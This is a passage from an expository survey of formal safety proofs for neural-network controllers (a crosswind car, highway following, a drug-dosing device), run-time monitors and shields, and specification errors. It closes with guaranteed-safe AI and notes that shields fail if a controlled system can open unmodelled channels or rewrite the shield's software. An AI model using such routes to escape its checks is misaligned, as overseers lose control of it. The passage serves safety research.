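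The method stores values on a fixed grid instead of wrapping sets in shapes, so it avoids the wrapping effect. On a simplified rover problem, a popular set-based tool produced an unsafe region 1.9 times as large over a 0.5-second horizon and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. Values between grid points are still numerical approximations, so a value barely above zero should be treated with caution.

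The main limitation is the number of state variables. A grid with 101 points per dimension has about a million points in three dimensions and about a trillion in six. The landing aircraft that Li and colleagues analysed with a perception contract has six state variables, which is far too many for a plain grid of this kind.

### Does reachability stop at a finite horizon?

The time horizons so far have been 7 seconds for the racing car, 20 for the aircraft and up to 5 for the rover, which fits Daggitt and colleagues' description of current tools. They also make the stronger claim that automated reachability methods would not help prove the theorem about the crosswind car, but this depends on how the car is modelled.

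Reachability analysis can also prove safety over an infinite horizon. Suppose the set a tool computes for step 8 lies inside the set for step 7. The states reachable at step 9 then lie inside the set for step 8, and the same argument applies to every later step. If the first eight sets satisfy the predicate, the system is safe at every step.

For the car with an exact sensor, this already happens at the second step if the tool uses slanted shapes and tracks only p and m. The set of reachable states is the line from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) after one step, and it is the same line after two. The backward computation ends just as quickly. With the original sensor and a network that has the network property, the opponent can push the car off the road at the next step exactly when |q| > 2. Going back another step adds no states, because the network always brings q back below 2.

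In practice, the wrapping effect can make each computed set larger than the last, so that it never fits inside its predecessor. The true set may also keep growing. In the original model, wind and velocity have no limit, so a tool that tracks them separately will find new states at every step. Daggitt and colleagues are therefore right about the model as they wrote it. But only the sum of wind and velocity matters, and reachability can prove the theorem once the model is rewritten in terms of that sum.

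Repetition in the environment can also remove the need to verify long runs. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using the structure of the racing track in this way. If every run that enters a corridor in a certain set of states also enters the next corridor in that set, then a proof for one corridor and one corner covers any number of laps. They did not try to prove such a result, and their seven-second runs end in the middle of a corridor.

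### Certificates that need only one step

A designer can propose the final set and check a single step, instead of computing sets until they stop growing. Junnarkar and colleagues do this with a function V that assigns a number to each state. They show that if V(x) ≤ ρ, then V is still at most ρ one step later, for every permitted disturbance and world-model error. By induction, a system that starts in the region where V ≤ ρ never leaves it. A function used this way is called a certificate.

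The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives a condition of this type that separates the controller's effect from the disturbance's. Let ψ(w) measure the size of the disturbance w, and let ν be the largest permitted size. The condition is

*V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), with ν ≤ κρ,*

for some κ between 0 and 1. The controller removes at least a fraction κ of V at each step, and the disturbance can put back at most ν. Starting from V(x) ≤ ρ, the new value is therefore at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ.

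For example, suppose a controller halves a car's distance x from the centre line at each step, and the disturbance then moves the car by up to 1, so that x′ = x/2 + w. Take V(x) = |x|, ψ(w) = |w|, κ = ½ and ν = 1. The condition holds if ρ is at least 2. If the road's edges are at 3 and −3, ρ can be at most 3, so any value from 2 to 3 gives a proof. The certificate for a more complicated system might be a neural network, but the argument is the same.

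The verifier in the tutorial, α,β-CROWN, only accepts boxes as input regions, and the region V ≤ ρ is seldom a box. The tutorial therefore encloses the region in a box and asks the verifier to prove, for every state and disturbance in it, that at least one of these holds:

- the state is outside the region, V(x) > ρ;
- the disturbance is too large, ψ(w) > ν;
- the inequality for V(x′) holds, and the next state is still in the box.

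The first two alternatives exempt cases that the guarantee doesn't cover. Requiring the inequality throughout the box would be simpler, but the inequality would often fail in the corners, even for a good certificate.

To check the condition, α,β-CROWN encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines. For instance, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero lies below the line (x + 1)/2 for inputs from −1 to 1. The verifier combines these lines into a lower bound for the whole formula. If the bound is too low to prove the condition, it splits the box in two and tries again on each half, where straight lines fit better. In this example, splitting at zero makes the fit exact. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of small boxes at once. If time runs out, the result is undecided.

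Proofs for continuous systems often use a barrier function h instead, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For some positive α, h must never fall faster than αh. On the road, h could be 3 − p near the right-hand edge. If α is 0.5 per second, a car 1 unit from that edge may approach it at no more than 0.5 units per second, and a car at the edge must not move outwards. The tutorial states this condition without a disturbance. For a robust guarantee, the condition would have to hold under every permitted disturbance.

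Junnarkar and colleagues train the controller and V together on counterexamples. They build V by multiplying a quadratic formula by a factor that a neural network computes, and they limit the factor so that V cannot become negative. After training, the verifier tests different values of ρ to find the largest region it can prove. The proof does not rely on the training, because a poor certificate fails the verifier's check.

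In the tutorial, the controller receives the true state. If a controller has no memory, a designer could include sensor error by feeding it x + e and treating the error e as another disturbance bounded by a box. The crosswind car's controller uses each reading twice, so the stored reading would have to be part of the state, as it is in the original model.

### Collision-freedom on a highway

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, prove a property without a time limit for a car that follows another on a straight, single-lane road. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, a language in which a program can contain both decisions and differential equations. The specification has the form

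*A → [(control; motion)\*] S.*

The star means "repeated any number of times", and the brackets mean "after every possible run". So the formula means that if A holds at the start, S holds however long the car drives. As in the car's proof, a person has to find an invariant that each repetition preserves.

Here "control" is a rule that permits a range of actions rather than a particular controller. The rear car may choose any acceleration that would still let it stop in time if the car in front braked as hard as possible. If the chosen acceleration fails this test, the rear car must brake. The car in front may accelerate and brake freely within its physical limits. The rear car reacts at irregular intervals of at most T seconds, and its braking force may vary above a guaranteed minimum.

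Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and can always brake at 5 m/s² or more, so it needs up to 90 m to stop. The front car travels at 25 m/s and can brake at up to 10 m/s², so it might stop in as little as 31.25 m. If both cars are 5 m long, the distance between their front bumpers must be more than 90 − 31.25 + 5 = 63.75 m, even if the rear car brakes immediately. If the rear car may hold its speed for another second before braking, that distance must be more than 93.75 m. If it may accelerate at 3 m/s² for that second, the distance must be more than 114.15 m.

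The proof treats all these quantities as symbols, so it covers every combination of car length, reaction time, speed limit and braking force that satisfies a few basic conditions. It also covers the case where the other car is behind. The starting condition excludes states from which a crash is already unavoidable.

The theorem guarantees safety for any controller that obeys the rule. To check whether a neural network obeys it, Prebet and colleagues derived a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, much like the network property for the crosswind car. The network scores three actions (brake, hold speed and accelerate), and the car takes the one with the highest score. The condition contains squared speeds, so they used NCubeV, a verifier that accepts polynomials. The network also receives information about up to three more cars, and they assumed that each of these is slower than the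 car ahead of it.

The first network failed the check, which took 3.6 hours. Prebet and colleagues counted 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment and 3,593 in one they label "braking". A second network, intended as an improvement, also failed, with 4,852 and 8,713 crashes. These counts don't show how often the networks would crash in ordinary traffic, because they come from a search for unsafe behaviour. The check only considers states in the invariant, so according to the model, braking would have prevented the collision in every unsafe state the check found.

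The result without a time limit therefore applies to the rule and to any network that a monitor forces to obey it, but not to either trained network alone. The proof also assumes that the car has exact values for both positions and speeds.

### A device that doses a drug

In the medical example, Daggitt and colleagues prove that a neural network never gives a patient enough of a drug to push its concentration in the blood above a safe limit. The concentration changes continuously, but the network acts only at fixed intervals. They wrote the proof in Rocq and believe it is the first of its kind in a general-purpose theorem prover.

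The model treats the body as a single volume of blood. At time t after a dose D, the dose contributes a concentration of

*C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V_d(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),*

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug and V_d is the volume of blood. The contribution rises to a peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all doses so far, so the proof has to keep track of the whole list of doses.

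The key assumption is that the time between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak. When the network chooses a new dose, the contributions of all earlier doses have then stopped rising. From that moment, the total can never exceed the present concentration plus the peak of the new dose. The network property follows directly. If c is the present concentration and N(x) is the dose that the network chooses for input x, it requires

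*c + peak of N(x) ≤ the safe limit.*

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. The total is safe until the next dose by the induction hypothesis, and after it by the network property. Without the assumption about timing, the network could give a second dose while the first was still taking effect, and the current concentration would underestimate the later concentration.

The file Vehicle exported to Rocq uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V_d = 10, a safe limit of 30 and an interval of 2 between doses, all without units. With these values, a dose reaches its peak after 0.25, well before the next dose, and each unit of the drug adds at most about 0.0415 to the concentration. The network may therefore give a dose of up to about 722 units when the concentration is zero, and about 361 when it is 15.

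The formula for the peak contains exponentials, which the solver Marabou can't handle. Vehicle's specification replaces them with decimals that slightly overestimate the peak, which is the safe direction for an error, and a separate part of the Rocq proof shows that they do. The formula also gives negative values for times before a dose, which the model replaces with zero. To handle this, Daggitt and colleagues had to prove a new fact about the derivative of the larger of two functions, which is now part of the mathematical library they used. The complete proof is about 1,200 lines long.

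The network has five inputs (concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and one output. It was trained with Vehicle to show that a network can satisfy the specification. The theorem doesn't establish whether the network treats patients well. The proof in Rocq covers all positive values of kₐ, kₑ and V_d with kₐ ≠ kₑ, but Marabou checks the network only for particular values. The network would therefore have to be checked again for a patient who eliminates the drug at a different rate, though the same proof would still apply.

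The exported version of the property differs slightly from the one above. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, it requires only that the dose be below 0.001. At a concentration of exactly 30, such a dose could raise the total to 30.00004. Daggitt and colleagues say they had to adapt the specification because Marabou has difficulty with strict inequalities. An excess this small is medically irrelevant, but the exported property, as printed, does not imply the one the theorem assumes.

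The model has no sensor error, but it would be easy to include. If the measured concentration could be too low by up to ε, the network would have to leave an extra margin of ε. With ε = 1, the largest dose at a reading of zero falls from 722 to 698. This controller uses a single reading and doesn't have to infer how fast the concentration is changing, so the error counts only once, rather than three times as it does for the crosswind car.

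### Horizon, size, sensors and effort

| Method and study | Horizon | State | Sensor error | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability (Ivanov and colleagues) | 7 seconds | 4 variables | None | Models of the car and laser; a division of the starting set |
| Hamilton-Jacobi analysis (Lin and colleagues) | 20 seconds for the aircraft, up to 5 for the rover | 3 variables | Bounded, worst case | A model and error bounds |
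| Certificate (*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*) | Unlimited | 1 or 2 variables in the worked examples | None | The form of the certificate; a training method |
| Differential dynamic logic (Prebet and colleagues) | Unlimited | Position, speed and acceleration of two cars, and a clock | None | A control rule, an invariant and a proof |
| Rocq (Daggitt and colleagues) | Unlimited | The list of all doses so far | None | An invariant and about 1,200 lines of proof |

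None of these five studies combines an unlimited horizon with sensor error, as the theorem about the crosswind car does. This seems to reflect researchers' modeling choices rather than a limit of the methods. On the highway, for example, suppose the measured distance can be 1 m too large and the front car's measured speed 1 m/s too high. A front car measured at 25 m/s might be doing 24, and could then stop in 2.45 m less than expected. Adding 3.45 m to the required distance covers both errors. The existing proof would still work, because an acceleration that passes the test for the worst state consistent with the measurements also passes it for the actual state.

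The methods also differ in how much must be redone when the design changes. If the highway car's reaction time doubles, the theorem still holds, because the reaction time is a symbol in the proof. But the condition on the network changes, and checking it again could take hours. If the rover's position estimate degrades faster in the dark, a program has to recompute the bounds on the network's actions, which takes about half an hour, and then solve the game again, which takes about 20 seconds. A new steering network for the racing car would require about another 53 hours of computing, but hardly any human work.

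## How can a proved property still fail in practice?

The theorem about the crosswind car covers wind shifts of up to 1. Under the control law y − 2x, sensor errors can leave the car heading for a point 0.75 units from the centre line. A gust that shifts the wind by 3 can then carry the car to 3.75, well off the road. The theorem remains true because it doesn't cover gusts that strong.

### When a gust exceeds the bound

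One such run starts in still air with sensor errors of 0.25 and −0.25. The car moves to 0 and then to −0.5, where its velocity is 1.25. The gust takes it off the road, to −0.5 + 1.25 + 3 = 3.75. If the sensor reads correctly at that moment, the law returns a correction of −0.75 − 2 × 3.75 = −8.25, and in a steady wind the car is back on the road one step later, at −0.25.

A neural network might do much worse. If it deviates by its full tolerance, the car can be heading for a point almost 2 units out when the gust comes, and the gust then carries it almost to 5. Marabou also checked the network only for readings between −3.25 and 3.25, so at a reading of 3.75 the network might return any correction, including one that steers the car further out.

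The designers could use the solver to check a wider range. If the network property holds for all readings within 5.25, a single shift of 3 takes the car off the road for one step at most, because the calculation that gives |q| < 2 doesn't depend on where the car is. They could instead avoid running the solver again by switching to the formula y − 2x whenever either reading is beyond 3.25. The formula has the network property for all readings, so the combination has it too. Neither solution keeps the car on the road during the gust.

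### Comparing the motion with the model

A run-time monitor is a program that checks whether a running system's behaviour still fits the proof's assumptions. Fulton and Platzer (2018) use two such monitors in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* to protect an agent that learns by trial and error. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover from the highway example, derives both monitors from the verified model and proves them correct.

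The model monitor compares each observed step with the model's equations. In one example, a car on a straight line either accelerates at a fixed rate or coasts. If the rate is 2 m/s² and a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates for half a second, it should reach 11 m/s and cover 5.25 m. If it reaches only 10.4 m/s, perhaps because the wheels are slipping, the monitor reports a violation. The controller monitor checks whether the model permits the agent's proposed action.

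In Fulton and Platzer's justified speculative control, a monitor checks whether each step fits the model. If the last step fitted, the agent may choose only actions that the proof covers. After a violation it may choose any action, because the list of safe actions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong. An action on the list may then be no safer than any other. The safety theorem covers only runs in which the monitor never reports a violation. Fulton and Platzer also turn the monitor's condition into a reward, so that the agent learns to return to states where the model fits. In their simulated cruise control this reduced the number of unsafe states, a result they describe as preliminary.

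Handing over to a verified fallback controller is more cautious, but the fallback's proof usually relies on the same model. For example, the control law y − 2x is a good fallback after a gust but is useless if the steering has jammed.

A monitor also reacts only after the deviation has happened, and measurement error limits what it can detect. The crosswind car doesn't measure the wind, but the model's equations give the latest wind shift from three successive positions p₀, p₁ and p₂ and the correction c that the controller returned at p₁:

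*d = p₂ − 2p₁ + p₀ − c.*

The monitor must use sensor readings in place of the positions, so its estimate of the shift can be wrong by up to 1, which is four times the sensor bound. To avoid false alarms, it can react only to estimates above 2, so it can miss a real shift of 3. Under the exact law y − 2x, the estimate equals the latest reading. In the run above, that reading is 3.75, so the monitor raises an alarm, but by then the car has left the road. The gusts it misses are less harmful, because a shift of 3 that produces a reading of only 2 leaves the car at 2.25.

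### Why a single sensor cannot check itself

Fulton and Platzer assume that the agent observes the whole state directly. The crosswind car has only its position sensor, and no monitor can reliably detect from that sensor's readings that the sensor has failed. Suppose its error grows by 0.1 at every step, in still air and under the exact law:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
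| Sensor error | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| True position | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Sensor reading | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The car leaves the road at step 31 while its sensor reports that it is exactly on the centre line. A valid run produces the same readings. If the sensor is exact and the wind pushes the car to 0.1 at the first step and never again, the car returns to 0 and stays there. The controller also makes the same corrections in both runs, so a monitor that receives only readings and corrections cannot tell them apart.

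If the car had a second position sensor, the two readings should never differ by more than 0.5. The monitor would therefore detect the drift by step 8 at the latest, when the car is only 0.8 from the centre line. It would detect that one sensor is wrong but not which one, so the car needs a third sensor or a safe way to stop. Even three sensors don't help if they share a weakness, as three cameras do in fog.

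### Preparing several models

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use several candidate models in case a verified model is wrong. They create these by changing the verified model's equations to reflect ways reality might differ, then adjusting the control rule and proof to match. The agent may take only actions that are safe in every candidate model, and it discards a model when an observed step contradicts it. It can also choose actions that help rule out models, so that fewer restrictions remain.

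Suppose a car's brakes slow it by 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. At 20 m/s it needs 25 m to stop on the dry road and 50 m on the wet one, so at first it has to allow 50 m. If it brakes for half a second and loses 4 m/s, the wet-road model is wrong and 25 m is enough. On ice, where the brakes might slow it by only 2 m/s², the result of the same test fits neither model, so the car has no guarantee.

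The method can also discard a model too early. A car that rules out the wet-road model on a dry stretch has no protection when it reaches a wet stretch, unless the models allow the road surface to change.

### Assumptions that nothing satisfies

A theorem can also fail to protect anyone because no run meets its assumptions. Suppose a designer adopts both possible refinements of the car's sensor bound: a known bias, with errors between 0.4 and 0.6, and a limit of 0.05 on how much the error can change per step. The designer keeps the original starting state, in which the reading is correct. The first error must be at least 0.4 because of the bias and at most 0.05 because it follows an error of zero. No observation can meet both conditions, so the theorem covers only the empty list of observations. It is true for every controller, including one that never steers, and Agda would accept the proof.

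To rule out this mistake, the designer can prove that the bounds permit at least one observation in every state that satisfies the invariant. A quicker test is to try to prove the theorem for a controller that never steers. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions must be faulty.

For specifications in signal temporal logic, tools can search for such contradictions automatically. *STLSat* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether any signal can make a formula true. Earlier work had shown that checking for empty or redundant requirements reduces to this question, but it first translated the formula into a different logic and did not directly identify which requirements conflict. A useful tool returns a minimal conflict, which is a group of contradictory requirements that becomes consistent if any one of them is dropped. In the example, the minimal conflict consists of the bias, the limit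 on changes and the correct initial reading, so the designer knows to examine those three rather than the wind bound.

Some mistakes of this kind can be found without a special tool. Suppose someone swaps the two limits in the network property, so that it applies to readings above 3.25 and below −3.25. No reading meets both conditions, so Marabou would report that every network has the property. But the proof about the car would fail, because it has to show that the car's readings lie within the stated limits. The proof would not expose a mistake in the bounds on wind and sensor error, because the theorem only assumes those bounds.

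More often, some runs satisfy the assumptions, but runs under ordinary conditions do not. The remedy is to test the assumptions on recorded runs. If none of 1,000 independent recorded runs breaks a bound, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of runs do, as long as conditions stay the same. Checking the sensor bound this way requires a record of the true position from a better instrument. If some recorded runs break a bound, the designer can widen it until they fit, but this reduces the network's tolerance.

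### Do people read the formula correctly?

Researchers often recommend formal specifications on the grounds that people can read them. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, but none of those papers had tested it on anyone other than their own authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults. Each participant saw positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic that restricted the blue team's moves. Participants judged whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win the game, whether some permitted plan would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. Each participant judged 30 specifications, and they were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid,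 so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

The more dangerous errors were also more common. Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan instead of considering every plan. A safety property is a claim about every run, so people who check it this way would miss runs that violate it.

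The specifications appeared as raw formulas, English text and decision trees, and participants practised on all three formats. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar notation was not the whole problem. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

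In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to improve such judgements with active learning, a standard teaching method. Accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Active learning made no significant difference, with or without feedback, so it can't explain the higher score.

These studies set a hard task, because participants had to work out the consequences of a formula in an unfamiliar game where winning involved reaching the flag as well as avoiding opponents. People do better when they only have to understand what a formula describes. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic used an interface to ask about an agent's behaviour with temporal-logic queries, and most read and wrote the queries correctly. Their typical mistakes were to confuse "behind" with "in front of" and to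 ignore constraints. But these queries describe behaviour to look for, while a specification has to exclude every kind of unwanted behaviour, so reading it correctly is not enough.

Concrete runs may help reveal errors in a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool called STL Debugger, which generates example signals satisfying a formula. A user who sees an unwanted example knows the formula is wrong. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, say the tool helped them correct their own formulas.

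*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further by not requiring the user to write a formula. The user labels a few runs as acceptable or not, and a program finds formulas that fit the labels. It then shows the user a run that satisfies one of these formulas but violates another. In a delivery example, the program's current formula requires a later delivery after every pickup. A run with two pickups followed by one delivery satisfies this formula, but the user rejects the run, so the program has to look for a stricter formula.

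A question of this kind could reveal that |p| ≤ 3 leaves out the car's width. A car at p = 2.5 has its side at 3.4, so it satisfies |p| ≤ 3 but violates |p| + 0.9 ≤ 3. Someone who sees a drawing of this car will probably notice the overhang, even after approving |p| ≤ 3. But the program only compares its candidate formulas, so it can't ask this question unless one of them includes the car's width.

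### Specifications drafted by language models

Language models can now write the first draft of a formal property, but according to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), a draft can be grammatically correct and still not match the requirement, and people without training in logic struggle to tell. In the paper's method, the model also generates a short explanation that links each part of the formula to the original sentence. The paper also discusses drawing the formula as a timeline. If the model misinterprets the requirement, however, its explanation may repeat the error in fluent prose.

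*LTLGuard* (2026) tests open language models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters. It forces their output to follow the logic's grammar and gives them examples of similar translations. Using both methods together tended to do the most to improve how well the formulas captured the intended meaning. These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the result is more useful for designing such a tool than for judging what language models can achieve.

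A program specification states what a piece of code must do. In a study for *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications written by a language model about as highly as the correct reference versions. These ratings are weak evidence that the model's specifications are correct, because Siu and colleagues' participants did badly at this kind of judgement.

In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven students completed 18 of 21 tasks (85.7%) with a model's help. The sample is tiny, but the code came with tests that would pass only if the specification was right, so success didn't depend only on the students' opinion. A vehicle's designers can do the same by keeping a set of runs, each of which a correct specification must either accept or reject, and checking every draft against it.

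### Rounding and trust in the solver

The proof about the car uses exact numbers, but a computer rounds the result of nearly every calculation. The designers can also count this rounding against the car's budget. If the deployed network's output can differ from the exact output by up to 0.01, the solver has to prove the network property with 1.24 instead of 1.25.

In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about a millionth apart, so rounding rarely matters for this car unless many errors build up. Cheap hardware often uses 8-bit numbers, which allow only 256 values. If these values cover readings from −4 to 4, each reading can be off by about 0.016, which counts three times, like any sensor error. If 256 values cover corrections from −16 to 16, the output can be off by another 0.063. Together these errors use up 0.11 of the tolerance, before any rounding inside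 the network. That is small compared with a tolerance of 1.25, but almost a third of the 0.35 that remains when the whole car has to stay on the road.

Daggitt and colleagues point out that such networks often run on custom chips, and they know of no theorem prover that supports this step. Vehicle's fingerprint of the network file shows that Marabou checked that file, but not that a chip built from it computes the same function. Agda's use of fractions for real numbers is also sound only if the network avoids operations such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose values are generally not fractions.

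The theorem provers also don't recheck Marabou's answer. If a bug made the solver miss a violation, the provers would still accept the proof about the car, but it wouldn't apply to this network. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust the solver and Vehicle's compiler as well as the theorem prover, but they consider a translation mismatch unlikely because Vehicle's language is so small.

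Exporting a property that no function can have would be a worse fault. Rocq and Imandra accept the network property as an axiom, and a user could prove anything from a contradictory axiom. The Isabelle/HOL version limits the damage by confining the assumption to a separate context. This danger doesn't arise for the car, since the function y − 2x has the network property.

Solvers that produce proofs would remove much of the need to trust them. Suppose that, in one of the cases Marabou considers, the network's constraints imply that 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ is at least 3.9. The first of the car's two queries requires a value of at most 2.75. No value meets both conditions, so this case contains no violation. If the solver records which constraints it combined and in what proportions, a much simpler program can repeat the calculation in exact arithmetic.

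According to Daggitt and colleagues, researchers have begun to extend solvers in this way, and Imandra already has a verified checker that can import proofs from Marabou. Connecting such proofs to Vehicle is future work. The proof for a large network can involve very many cases, and the checker needs the network itself, but theorem provers handle large networks badly. A checked proof would still apply only to exact arithmetic, so the allowance for rounding would still be needed.

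### When the model and the simulator disagree

For highway driving, Prebet and colleagues found three differences between their verified model and the simulator in which they trained and tested their networks. The first was in the command to go faster, which the specification defines as accelerating up to the top speed. In the simulator, it raised a target speed instead, so the command made the car brake if it was already above the new target. They corrected this and retrained the networks.

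The second, more serious difference was that the specification allows the car in front to brake hard, but the simulator's other cars followed a model of congested traffic in which they rarely or never braked. The first network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs. When Prebet and colleagues made the other cars brake more often, it crashed in 99.6% of runs. The solver had already revealed the problem by finding 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network broke its condition.

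They also tested two ways of enforcing the verified rule while the car drives. A monitor replaces an unsafe action with one from a backup controller. A shield removes the unsafe actions and lets the network choose among the rest.

| | Crashes, original traffic | Crashes, braking traffic | Reward, original traffic | Reward, braking traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0% | 99.6% | 17.63 | 5.44 |
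| With monitor | 0% | 0% | 16.72 | 16.47 |
| With shield | 0% | 0% | 17.63 | 16.47 |

The shield did not reduce performance in the original traffic, and it prevented every crash when the other cars braked. A designer who relied on the original simulator would have seen no reason to install it.

The third difference appeared when Prebet and colleagues checked the second network. They asked whether braking would have saved the car in the unsafe states that the solver found. According to the proof, it always should have, but in the simulator 181 cases in the original traffic and 40 in the braking traffic still ended in a crash. They attribute such crashes to the simulator's arithmetic, which moves the cars in discrete time steps, whereas motion in the model is continuous.

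For example, suppose the simulator calculates the distance a car covers in each time step from its speed at the start of that step. With ten steps a second, a car that brakes from 30 m/s at 5 m/s² stops after 91.5 m instead of 90 m. A car in front that brakes from 25 m/s at 10 m/s² stops after 32.5 m instead of 31.25 m. The final gap between them is 25 cm too small, so cars that stop less than 25 cm apart in the proof collide in the simulator. With a hundred steps a second, the error is 2.5 cm.

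In these cases the model was closer to real traffic than the simulator was, because real drivers brake and real cars move continuously. But neither included sensor error, and since the two could agree without it, only measurements from real vehicles can reveal the omission.

### Can guarantees of this form cover advanced AI?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving advanced AI systems guarantees with the same parts as the theorem about the car: a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. The paper argues that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. It concludes that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. It also argues that such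 guarantees are plausibly feasible, and that systems with them could compete with those without.

The world model is the hardest part to extend. The car's state is four numbers, and the car affects the world only by changing its velocity. A system that writes software or advises people acts through computers, institutions and human decisions, for which nobody has comparable equations. Assuming the worst doesn't help much, because if people might respond to the system's advice in any way, the property can't be guaranteed, just as nothing could guarantee that the car stays on the road in an unlimited wind. Tighter bounds on human behaviour would need evidence, and much of it would predate such systems.

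The specification is no easier to get right. "On the road" takes only one inequality, yet its first version left out the width of the car. "Causes no serious harm" has no agreed formula, and one that came close would probably be much longer than the formulas that participants misjudged in the study by Siu and colleagues.

A guarantee can cover an advanced system without describing its internals. The theorem about the car holds for every controller with the network property, however intelligent. A shield can enforce that property if it checks each correction before the car carries it out. Likewise, the proof about the drug-dosing device would cover any system that chose the doses, as long as the device refused every dose that broke the limit. Advanced AI could even help write the models and proofs, since a small checker can find errors in a proof whoever wrote it, though it can't find errors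 in the model.

The guarantee holds only while the system acts through the channel that the model describes. The theorem would not cover a controller that could also send messages to the car's owner or rewrite the shield's software. The designers would have to close every such channel or include it in the model. Whether the proposal is feasible therefore depends on how much useful work advanced AI can do through channels narrow enough to model. Dosing a drug or designing a component to a fixed specification might be possible through such channels, but running a company would not.

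Someone can agree that developers should bear the burden of demonstrating safety and still doubt that a formal proof can do it. If no other evidence is good enough either, the requirement would in effect ban systems above the threshold until someone finds a method that works.
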